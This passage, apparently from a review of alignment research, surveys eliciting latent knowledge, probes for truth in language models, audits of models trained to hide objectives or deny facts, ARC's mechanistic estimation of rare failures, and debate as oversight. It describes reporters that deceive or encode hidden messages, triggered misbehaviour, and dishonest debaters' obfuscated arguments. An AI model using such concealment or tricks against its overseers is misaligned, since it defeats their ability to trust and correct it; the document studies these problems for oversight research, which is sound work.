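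To win a prize, a proposal had to defeat the counterexamples ARC had already listed. ARC then looked for a new one, so a winning proposal could still fail. Sam Marks, for instance, proposed penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly. Suppose a thief raises the fake screen a little faster on each attempt. The true situation hardly changes, but at some point the screen goes up between two frames of the video, and the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the predictor's state but completely changes its meaning, so the honest reporter's answer changes abruptly and is penalised.

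Another popular family of proposals rewarded the reporter for answers that helped a second AI system with some task, on the theory that honest answers carry more useful information. But a reporter can hide useful information in dishonest answers. For example, it might use claims about the far side of the Moon as a code, since nothing on camera contradicts them.

ARC grouped about 90 per cent of the submissions by the counterexamples they ran into, and announced no solution. It also noted that most entrants had pursued ideas it had already explored. This overlap could mean that there are few simple ideas and most have been tried, or that entrants tended to think along the same lines because they had all just read the same long report.

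### Looking for truth inside real models

Experimenters started with existing language models and questions whose answers they knew. They usually use a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations, which are the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Training a probe normally takes labelled examples, but people cannot label the cases that matter here. Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to train one without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

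Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no". The model reads both. After removing the average difference between "yes" and "no" statements, the researchers train a probe that gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ for the first and p⁻ for the second. The probe minimises

$$L = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

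averaged over all pairs. The first term asks that the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. On its own it would be satisfied by a probe that always answers 0.5. The second term rules this out: it costs such a probe 0.25 on every pair, while a probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 pays only 0.01.

Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was about four percentage points more accurate on average than asking the model directly. It also stayed accurate when the prompt encouraged the model to answer wrongly, so the result looked like a first, small case of a model's knowledge differing from its output.

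The argument for the method was that truth has a logical consistency that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that this consistency does not distinguish knowledge from other features. A probe can track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana", by setting p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero. A probe that tracks truth can't achieve a lower loss, so what the method finds in practice depends on which features stand out in the activations.

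Farquhar and colleagues then showed this happening. They added either "banana" or "shed" at random to prompts about film reviews, and the probe learned to detect which word was present instead of whether the review was good or bad. When they had a character called Alice give her opinion of each review, the probe tended to learn Alice's opinion. The random words are a minor engineering problem, which *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) partly fixes by grouping the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. Learning Alice's opinion is more serious, because a person's beliefs are exactly what a human simulator reports, and the clustering method is not presented as a way to separate what a model knows from what it represents somebody else as thinking.

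Burns had partly answered this objection in 2022, when he suggested that a very capable model would contain only a handful of truth-like features, such as what people would say and what the model itself has concluded. Researchers could therefore find them all and work out which was which. He might still be right, but the Alice result makes it harder to believe that there are so few, since every character in a text can add another set of beliefs.

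Alex Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, designed a cleaner test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They made 12 datasets and trained models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. A probe could then be trained on prompts without "Bob" and tested on prompts with it, where the model's output was wrong in a known way. The probes usually still tracked the right answer when the model gave the wrong one, especially in the middle layers.

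The best probe did use labels. The model's own answers separated true from false better in truthful contexts than in Bob's, and the probe recovered 89 per cent of that gap. When the test questions were harder than the ones used to train the probe, it recovered 75 per cent. The second figure is more relevant because the reporter in the vault also has to go from easy questions to hard ones. It is encouraging, though the researchers already had the answers even to the "hard" questions.

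In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues built four text datasets that resemble the vault example more closely. In each, a model predicts several measurements, and something may have tampered with all of them at once. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most datasets but fell short of the best achievable performance.

### Models trained to keep a secret

By 2025 researchers had moved on to models that actively conceal something. Marks, by then at Anthropic, and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit the supposed biases of the reward models used in RLHF, for example by putting chocolate into recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams who knew nothing of this had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams succeeded, all of which could examine the model's internals and its training data, which included documents describing the biases.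 The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed.

Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues followed later that year with three families of models that use a piece of information but deny having it. Models in one family behave as though they know the user is a woman, but deny knowing this when asked. In at least two of the three families, the most effective technique needed no access to the model's internals. The researchers wrote the opening words of the model's answer and let the model continue, and it often revealed the information.

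Some of this work amounts to building a reporter. In December 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues described "activation oracles", language models trained to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in plain English. The oracles could uncover information that fine-tuning had added to a model, even though they had never trained on a fine-tuned model's activations. They did better than every earlier method on three of four test tasks.

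In 2026 Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour that the models do not admit to, and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent did best with tools for questioning the models from outside. Some tools that worked well on their own helped the agent very little.

This is real progress on a practical problem, and all of it came after ARC's report. But in all of these experiments, researchers planted the secret, so they could check the answer, and the secret was easy for a person to understand. A model briefly fine-tuned to deny a fact may also hide it much less thoroughly than a model that learned concealment throughout its training, though nobody knows how much less.

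### Is it enough to succeed on average?

None of these results counts as a solution by the standard of 2021. A probe trained on statements that people have labelled true has the same ambiguity as the reporter in the vault, because "true" and "people would call it true" coincide on those statements. Good results on today's models could mean that training naturally produces honest translation, but they could equally mean that these models mostly use concepts close to ours, in which case the hard version of the problem hasn't come up yet.

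Average accuracy is also misleading when something is searching for the exceptions. Suppose a reporter catches 999 out of every 1,000 plans that tamper with the camera, which would be a strong result in a paper. If the vault's planner considers 10,000 such plans, about ten will get past the reporter, and those ten will look best.

A worst-case guarantee is arguably too strict a standard, since nobody asks for one from other engineering, and a possible counterexample is not necessarily a probable one. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that a reporter trained only on easy questions would turn out honest. They also expected that a practical attempt would use many of the ideas they had rejected as complete solutions. Several imperfect methods together may be much better than any one of them, provided they fail for different reasons. The disagreement is over whether they would. Combining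 methods will work if the danger is a set of unrelated bugs, but if the danger is that a very capable system's concepts stop matching human ones, the probes and the penalties are all likely to fail at about the same time.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, takes a position in between. His "Scientist AI" would predict the world without pursuing goals in it. It would learn from data that labels verified facts differently from things people have merely claimed, so that a confident statement of fact would not just be a prediction of what someone might say. According to the account of his December 2025 talk in FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, the approach does not fully solve ELK but gives sufficient guarantees for safety. A predictor with no goals would at least not search for plans that fool its overseers, which removes much of the pressure toward deception in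 the vault example. But the breaker could still object that people do the verifying, so a system could learn "what people would verify" instead of "what is true", and the two would again differ only where people are fooled.

The goal of a training strategy with no known counterexample is graded *not reached but still pursued*. ARC now pursues it through formal explanations of how a network produces its outputs. The milestone for the end of 2022 is *partly reached*, because by then ARC could say precisely how each of a long list of strategies fails, but it had neither a strategy with no known counterexample nor a single counterexample that explained why they all failed. The probes and auditing methods are by-products, but they are the part of this work that people can currently use to check a real model.

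## Why did ARC move from eliciting knowledge to explaining networks, and how far has it got?

An honest and a dishonest reporter could give identical answers in training, so ARC began to study why a network's outputs look good. Suppose someone could write down a formal explanation of why the predicted videos of the vault look good during training. The explanation would include the fact that the diamond is in its place and shows up on camera. When the system proposes a new plan, a program could check whether the same explanation still accounts for the good-looking video. If the video looks good because of a screen in front of the camera, the explanation would fail and the program would raise an alarm. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

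This is a smaller task than ELK because it doesn't require translating the network's knowledge into human terms. An alarm may be enough to reject a plan, even though it shows only that the usual reason is missing and could be triggered by something new but harmless.

The method needs explanations that are looser than proofs, because hardly anything about a large network can be proved. ARC uses the term "heuristic explanation" for a formal account of a network, possibly unreadable to people, that an algorithm can use to estimate the network's behaviour without proof.

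### Independent until shown otherwise

Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu took their model of such reasoning from mathematics in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). Most mathematicians believe that there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two), although nobody has proved it. Their reason is a short calculation. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime. If the primality of n tells us nothing about n + 2, both are prime with probability 1/(ln n)², and the expected number of pairs up to N is roughly

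$$\sum_{n=2}^{N} \frac{1}{(\ln n)^2}$$

which grows without limit. The presumption of independence is the step in the middle. It treats two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a relation.

New arguments can overturn an estimate of this kind. The same calculation predicts infinitely many primes n for which n + 1 is also prime, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Taking parity into account reduces that estimate to almost nothing and raises the one for twin primes, since n + 2 is odd whenever n is. Christiano and his co-authors wanted a general algorithm that would accept arguments like these and revise its estimates accordingly, but they didn't find one.

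To apply this to networks, ARC also needs the arguments to exist. It relies on what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, which holds that a sufficiently surprising mathematical fact always has a reason. For example, a circuit built from random reversible gates might return every input unchanged. If such circuits behave like random shufflings of the possible inputs, the chance of this on N bits is 1 in (2ᴺ)!, or about 1 in 2.6 × 10³⁵ for five bits. Anyone who found such a circuit would look for a cause, such as a second half that undoes the first. ARC is betting that a network's surprising competence has a cause in the same sense, and that a formal account of it need not be much longer than the network.

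### Failures too rare to see

ARC's other main application is low-probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model does something terrible when the event is too rare to turn up in tests. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testing in 2025 might never trigger the bad behaviour, but by 2032 it would be common.

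ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows what an explanation of a network could add to random testing. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Observing the catastrophe by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ trials. Someone who knew from the network's structure that the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately, with about three million trials in total, and multiply the results. Without knowing the structure, they couldn't safely multiply, because if all three conditions had a common trigger, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

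In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested several methods for estimating how often a model would produce a particular rare token, using transformers (the type of network behind language models) with one to four layers. One family of methods searched for inputs that produced the token, then corrected for the bias the search introduced. The other fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal numbers and extrapolated into its tail. Both did better than plain sampling, but searching did better than extrapolating. That was awkward for ARC, which wants a method more like extrapolation. Searching works only if it can find a bad input, and a capable model might misbehave only in response to a trigger that nobody can construct.

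### A test for explanations

Until 2025 ARC had no agreed way to tell whether an estimate was good enough. It then adopted random sampling as the standard. The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, for any architecture, some estimator given the weights and a suitable explanation does at least as well as running the network on random inputs for the same computing time.

More exactly, let M be a network with weights θ. Averaging its output over 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. The estimator G receives the weights, an explanation π of about the same length as the weights, and a randomly chosen context c, which acts as a question about the network. It may take about as long as the sampling would, and must achieve

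$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

ARC's first version had a loophole that let the explanation just state the answer. The context closes it because a short explanation cannot list the answers to every possible question.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word that ARC has not managed to define formally. Roughly, it may not extrapolate from behaviour it has examined to behaviour it hasn't. Suppose a rough argument gives 0 as a network's average output, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. Without a structural explanation linking those 100 cases to the rest, a mechanistic estimator gives 100/2ⁿ, where n is the number of bits in an input. The restriction is deliberate, because a model that behaves well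 only when it recognises a test would mislead a sampler every time.

ARC asks only that the estimator match sampling, because some networks are effectively random and explaining them helps little. It expects the estimator to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have far more structure to exploit.

ARC also needs a way to find the explanation. It proposes to build it step by step during training, using about as much computation as the training itself. In June 2026 Michael Winer, writing for ARC, used cryptography to argue against waiting until training is over. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that in practice its code reveals only what the program does. Inspecting the finished weights of such a network would be hopeless, but someone who had watched the structure form might still have an explanation.

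### From one neuron to a random network

A single neuron shows how an estimator can beat sampling. Let its input x follow the standard normal distribution, and let it output x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Its average output is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,x)] = \int_0^\infty x\,\frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dx = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399$$

The variance of the output is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341. The standard error of an average over N draws is the square root of 0.341/N, so sampling needs about 341,000 draws to bring it down to 0.001, while the formula gives the exact average without running the neuron.

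A neuron in the next layer receives a weighted sum of many such outputs. The mean and variance of the sum can be calculated from the means, variances and covariances of the previous layer's outputs. In a wide network with random weights, the sum is nearly normal, so a similar formula gives the neuron's average output, and the calculation can continue layer by layer.

The neurons' values are only nearly normally distributed, so treating them as normal introduces small errors that build up with depth. To correct for these errors, ARC tracks cumulants, a family of statistics that begins with the mean, the variance and the covariance. For a normal distribution, every cumulant above the second order is zero, so the higher orders measure departures from normality. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness, including the joint lopsidedness of several neurons, and higher orders capture subtler departures.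 Cumulant propagation estimates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer.

The computation required rises steeply with the order. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 pairs to track at second order and nearly 17 million triples at third. For a layer of width n, ARC's 2025 sketch went up to the highest order d for which nᵈ is smaller than the number of samples it was competing with. Against a million samples, this rule limits a layer of 256 neurons to second order.

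ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reported that a refined version works. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network of this layered kind.) At a fixed depth and comparable error, its computing time grows more slowly than sampling's by a factor of the width, so it must be faster once the network is wide enough. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions were more accurate than sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes matched its error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage was even greater for rare events. Using about as much arithmetic as N samples, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N to within 30 per cent, where sampling is nearly useless.

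This result is a theorem supported by an experiment, and few others in this agenda have both. It is also less practical than it sounds. ARC notes that its code often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has tuned it for the hardware, and that the computation required scales poorly with network depth. ARC also trained a small network directly on the method's estimates, but ordinary training worked at least as well.

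### Trained networks

All these results are for untrained networks. ARC compares them to the base case of a proof by induction, with each training step as the inductive step. But training can make particular high-order cumulants important, so the estimator can no longer safely drop them and needs information about which ones to keep.

ARC's first serious attempt, in 2025, was on a network with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights is trained. The estimate for this network requires computing an infinite sum. ARC could fit the quantities needed for the sum into the explanation, and it could add them up by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input. It was still looking for an efficient way to add them up when the difference in size was smaller.

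ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, shows how far away the goal is. One of its networks, with 432 parameters, finds the second-largest number in a list of ten. ARC says that matching sampling on this network, or on most of the larger ones in the collection, would be "a major research breakthrough". Every network in the collection has fewer than 1,500 parameters, while the models people worry about have billions or trillions.

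### Which facts need explaining?

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left sceptical of its agenda. With ARC's support, he wrote a series about the obstacles it faced, and ARC publicised the posts on its site.

Matolcsi's biggest worry was about facts that have no explanation inside a network, which he called empirical regularities. A language model completes "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text does, and no analysis of the weights will find a deeper reason. He saw no principled way to decide which regularities an explanation may accept as brute facts. If "Obama follows Barack" is one, then perhaps "the model behaves well when asked to" is one too, and an explanation that accepts that is useless for detecting deception.

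A related problem is how to divide the search's computation. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. A search that rewards deep explanations might run out of computation rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which the model doesn't use, before it reached anything to do with deception.

Some good explanations also depend on somebody's goals. We expect food on the shelves of a shop because competent people have the job of putting it there. By the same reasoning, the camera will keep showing a diamond because the vault system is competent and has that goal. This explanation accounts for the picture equally well whether the diamond is safe or stolen.

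In 2025 ARC was willing to accept some facts about pure computation, such as the value of a chess queen, without explanation. By 2026 it said that everything inside a purely computational system must be explained, and that only facts about the outside data may be taken as given. It prefers the simplest of these facts. "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that favours simple facts would not choose it. Winer adds that people can learn about the data by ordinary sampling because nobody has optimised nature to fool them, whereas gradient descent may have shaped a model to do so.

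ARC now wants one explanation of the whole model, about as large as the model itself, instead of a separate one for each question. The explanation omits unimportant details that have no structure, and the estimator works them out when it runs.

These are better answers than Matolcsi had when he was at ARC, and ARC is right that they would be easier to prove wrong. They also make the first step harder, because ARC has now committed to explaining everything that a large network computes, and it has not yet explained a trained network with 432 parameters. ARC accepts that this makes the agenda more ambitious, and expects that if it fails, it will fail on pure computation before real data becomes the main problem. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to judge it.

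### The state of the work in 2026

In June, Winer described a plan to detect structure in a model as training adds it, use that structure to improve an estimate of how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model to lower that estimate. Estimators for random networks are the most advanced part. On using structure, he says that ARC does not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". ARC has spent very little time on real data, and little recently on what the model should be aligned to.

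ARC now treats anomaly detection, where this line of research began, as optional and has mostly set it aside for now. Winer writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He cannot say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many of his colleagues still think it is possible.

ARC also sought outside help by launching a competition with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests, to estimate the average activations of random networks within a fixed budget of arithmetic. Entrants could use any method, including sampling. The first phase used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, compared with four layers in ARC's main result.

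The best methods in the contest's first phase tended to be variations of sampling, at least on the public scores, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. A typical strong entry replaces random inputs with a fixed set of points spread very evenly over the possible directions. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes one such entry, which scored 4.2 times better than the contest's reference method, ordinary sampling.

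*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an unofficial digest of the methods that another entrant compiled with help from a language model, reports that one team improved on ARC's approach by compressing the fourth-order cumulants. This cut the error by 77 per cent compared with a version that stopped at third order, but the error was still 7.94 times that of evenly spread sampling on the same networks. Tracking the fourth order in full took about 200 times as much computation as the compressed version and gave a worse estimate, so more computation alone would not have made the method as accurate as sampling.

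The organisers made the second phase's networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, explicitly to give methods like ARC's a better chance. That is sensible if the contest is meant to generate ideas, and ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say that ARC is most interested in mechanistic methods. But a win on the new networks would be weaker evidence for the matching sampling principle, which is supposed to hold for every architecture. The first phase doesn't refute the principle, since there may be a better estimator that no entrant thought of. The deadline for the second phase was 17 October 2026, and neither phase had official final results by early October.

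### Christiano's two bets

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and presents ARC's work as the most promising single backup.

He thinks the plan depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Gradient descent finds the network, so with the right set-up it might also find the explanation. He is somewhat encouraged by the history of mathematics, where people have usually explained the patterns they noticed, but he still rates the second bet at "less than 50-50".

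The comparison with mathematics seems to me the weakest part of the case.

Mathematicians used the same minds to notice those patterns and later to explain them, but gradient descent finds a network's behaviour through an enormous number of small adjustments that nobody follows.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to handle models trained on real-world data, and to answer questions about their behaviour that cannot be answered by sampling. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years, including smaller ways it might help, would lower the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent.

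He also says that if ARC fails, there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months, or between February and August 2027. Few alignment agendas have given a similar timeframe for finding out whether they have failed.

ARC's 2021 goal was a training strategy for ELK with no known counterexample. It keeps the grade *not reached but still pursued*, which is a little generous now that anomaly detection, the part of the plan closest to ELK, is a low priority. In 2026, ARC described its present goal as producing mechanistic estimates that "outperform random sampling for any trained neural network", and this too is *not reached but still pursued*. The milestone of doing so for wide random networks of fixed depth is *reached*, although ARC already believed it had the algorithm when it published the problem in 2025.

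## Does debate let a weak judge supervise a stronger system?

Debate researchers treat the network as a closed box and train a second AI system to attack its answers, whereas ARC wants to supervise a network by explaining what goes on inside it. The goal of debate dates from 2018, when Irving and colleagues hypothesised that the best play in such a debate "produces honest, aligned information far beyond the capabilities of the human judge".

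### How the game works

In debate, two agents each state an answer to a question. They choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the agent that said the most true and useful things. After training, developers can use an agent's opening answer and skip the argument.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them sees no way to change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has given up on Alaska. So the judge hears a single line of argument and doesn't have to compare every destination.

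Irving and colleagues' central claim was that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that was true, they hoped, honesty would be the best strategy for both agents, and training them against each other would find it. They also hoped that the resulting agents would be about as capable as agents trained without safety measures. Otherwise developers would have a reason to avoid the method.

### One branch out of a million

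Counting prime numbers shows why a short debate might settle a long argument. Suppose the question is how many primes are below 2²⁰ (1,048,576). The judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to check a million of them. The right answer is 82,025, and one debater, Alice, says 82,026.

Bob asks Alice to split her total between the two halves of the range. She gives 43,390 for the lower half, which is correct, and 38,636 for the upper half, which is one too many. Bob disputes the upper half, and Alice has to split that figure in the same way. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests it. The argument could have ended at any of about a million numbers, but the judge has checked only 20 sums and one number. Alice could have put the error elsewhere in the range, but as long as her sums add up, at least one half must be wrong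 at each split, and Bob can dispute that half.

In general, let H be the judge's procedure for deciding a question q after hearing the statements x₀, x₁ and so on. Alice can win if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\,\forall x_3 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots)$$

Alice can win if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until the judge agrees with her. Debate with no statements corresponds to the complexity class P, and debate with one statement corresponds to NP, the level of RLHF. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

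Irving and colleagues called this comparison an analogy, and its weak point is that it assumes perfect play. In each round, Bob must know which half of Alice's count is wrong. He can count the primes below a million himself, which takes 20 rounds of debate to check, but he couldn't count the primes in a range that took 2,000 rounds, even though the judge would have only about 2,000 sums to check.

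Researchers made two related proposals in the same year. In iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei, a person breaks a task into smaller ones and passes them to a model trained to imitate people doing such tasks. A new model then learns to imitate the person and the first model working together, and the process repeats. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that each round lets the model imitate a deeper tree of subtasks. In recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike and colleagues, people train AI assistants on tasks they can evaluate, then use the assistants to help evaluate harder ones. All three methods are meant to extend human judgement by dividing up the work, but in debate the judge looks at only one branch of the argument.

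### Arguments too large to check

OpenAI tried the game with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that dishonest debaters had several effective tricks, most of which had a remedy. For example, a debater could say something ambiguous and later claim whichever meaning was convenient. The new rules for AI debaters address this by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement, which doesn't know what was said afterward. In theory, this cross-examination extends the method from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class of problems, again for debaters with unlimited computing power.

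They had no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. A debater with a false answer builds one by finding a related claim that would support the answer and has roughly an even chance of being true even though the answer is wrong. The debater asserts that claim, supports it with another chosen the same way, and keeps going. Eventually there are so many claims that some must be false, but neither debater knows which.

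Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater says that it has no factors because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but can't say which without narrowing down the factors. A sensible judge would probably see through this argument. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss because the honest ones were also long, and a single mistake could invalidate them too.

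The honest debater can then say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If one of an argument's 1,048,576 steps is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has about a 1 in 52,000 chance of finding it.

This removes most of what the PSPACE result seemed to offer. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, if the debaters have realistic computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, roughly those with a complete written proof that the judge can check quickly with the help of random numbers. MA is thought to be little or no larger than NP, and debate was meant to go beyond NP. They also noted that an expert's confidence often comes from experience and may not rest on a compact argument that a layperson could follow.

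### Two repairs

In the 2018 result, honest debaters might need an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side always succeeds in a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that can use exponentially many. The protocols also cover AI systems that behave partly at random, which the earlier method for checking a long simulation did not.

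The remaining condition is that the honest debater can produce an argument in steps people can judge. This is hard to meet. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument may be far too long for an AI system to write out, even when the system's own reasoning is short. Debaters would then have to choose which parts of the argument to explore, and the obfuscation problem would return.

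*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and others, 2025) addresses this problem. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now gives each one a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice can challenge an estimate, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither of them can find the flaw, Alice can't tell which of Bob's estimates is wrong either, so a hidden flaw doesn't help her. A theorem in the paper makes this precise for debaters with limited computing power.

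The protocol assumes stability, meaning that small changes in Bob's probabilities do not change the conclusion. Suppose a sound argument has 100 necessary steps, and Bob can be only 99 per cent sure of each. If he treats them as independent, he will put the chance that they all hold at 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and the argument will look weak. When stability fails, the protocol gives no answer, which is safer than a wrong answer but could happen often. In the physics debates, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of individual points before the honest side could win, so at least some honest arguments are this fragile.

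### When the debaters know more than the judge

Language models could not sustain an argument in 2018, so Irving and colleagues first tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole picture, while the judge, a small network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels, saw only the pixels they revealed. The players took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4 per cent on random pixels to 88.9 per cent on pixels chosen in debate. With four, it rose from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent. In these tests, the dishonest player had to name its digit in advance. Without that rule, accuracy with six pixels fell to 74.4 per cent.

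The result shows that honesty had an advantage in this game, but the players could not fake a pixel, and most arguments contain claims that are harder to verify. The players also used a search algorithm and did not learn, so the test could not show what training would do.

Later researchers kept giving debaters information that the judge lacked, and many did so with questions about long stories. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people who knew a story write arguments for a right and a wrong answer, then showed these to people who had not read all of it. The arguments did not make the readers more accurate, and neither did a second round of counter-arguments. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) allowed longer debates between skilled human debaters, who could quote passages that the judge knew to be genuine. Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate, compared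 with 74 per cent after a "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong.

Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. After a debate, model judges were right 76 per cent of the time and human judges 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent for judges who had neither the story nor a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found the same effect when models learned by debating against themselves, but not when a lone consultant was trained to persuade.

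These are good results for debate, but they may come mostly from debaters helping the judge find evidence, for example by quoting the decisive sentence. A judge of a superhuman system may have all the evidence and still be unable to follow what that evidence implies.

### When the judge can see everything

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) tested debate with weak models judging strong ones on mathematics, coding and logic as well as reading. Debate beat consultancy when the researchers assigned the consultant a side at random. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for the answer directly.

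Studies disagree partly because they compare debate with different baselines. A consultant who must defend a wrong answer half the time is a poor adviser, so almost any method looks good in comparison. Assigning sides also departs from the 2018 design. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an agenda in which each debater argues for an assigned answer. This setup can show that honesty wins, but not that a debater free to choose its answer would be honest.

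Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed this handicap. One model solved a problem and defended its solution, a second copy agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 14 to 16 points on three of five pairs of models, with a smaller gain of 7 points for one of them under a simpler prompt. The other two pairs showed no benefit. (The score gives equal weight to success on right and wrong solutions.)

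In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without testing it. The share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected right ones about as often as before, so they had not merely become more suspicious. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals added no measurable improvement. Leaving out the rebuttals would save compute, but the PSPACE argument depends on a long exchange.

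Five pairs is a small sample, and the successful ones were also the most capable. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and concluded that debate helps only if the judge is above some threshold of ability. The results of *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) are consistent with this. Its weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better when the two advisers worked through their disagreement together than when they debated, while the stronger judges did about 3 per cent worse. If this is right, debate is least helpful to weak judges, who would need it most.

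Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) used four games and a chess rating system to try to measure how oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. At a gap of 400 points, which in chess makes the stronger player roughly a ten-to-one favourite, oversight through debate succeeded about 52 per cent of the time, the highest rate among the four games. Success fell further as the gap widened.

### People as judges

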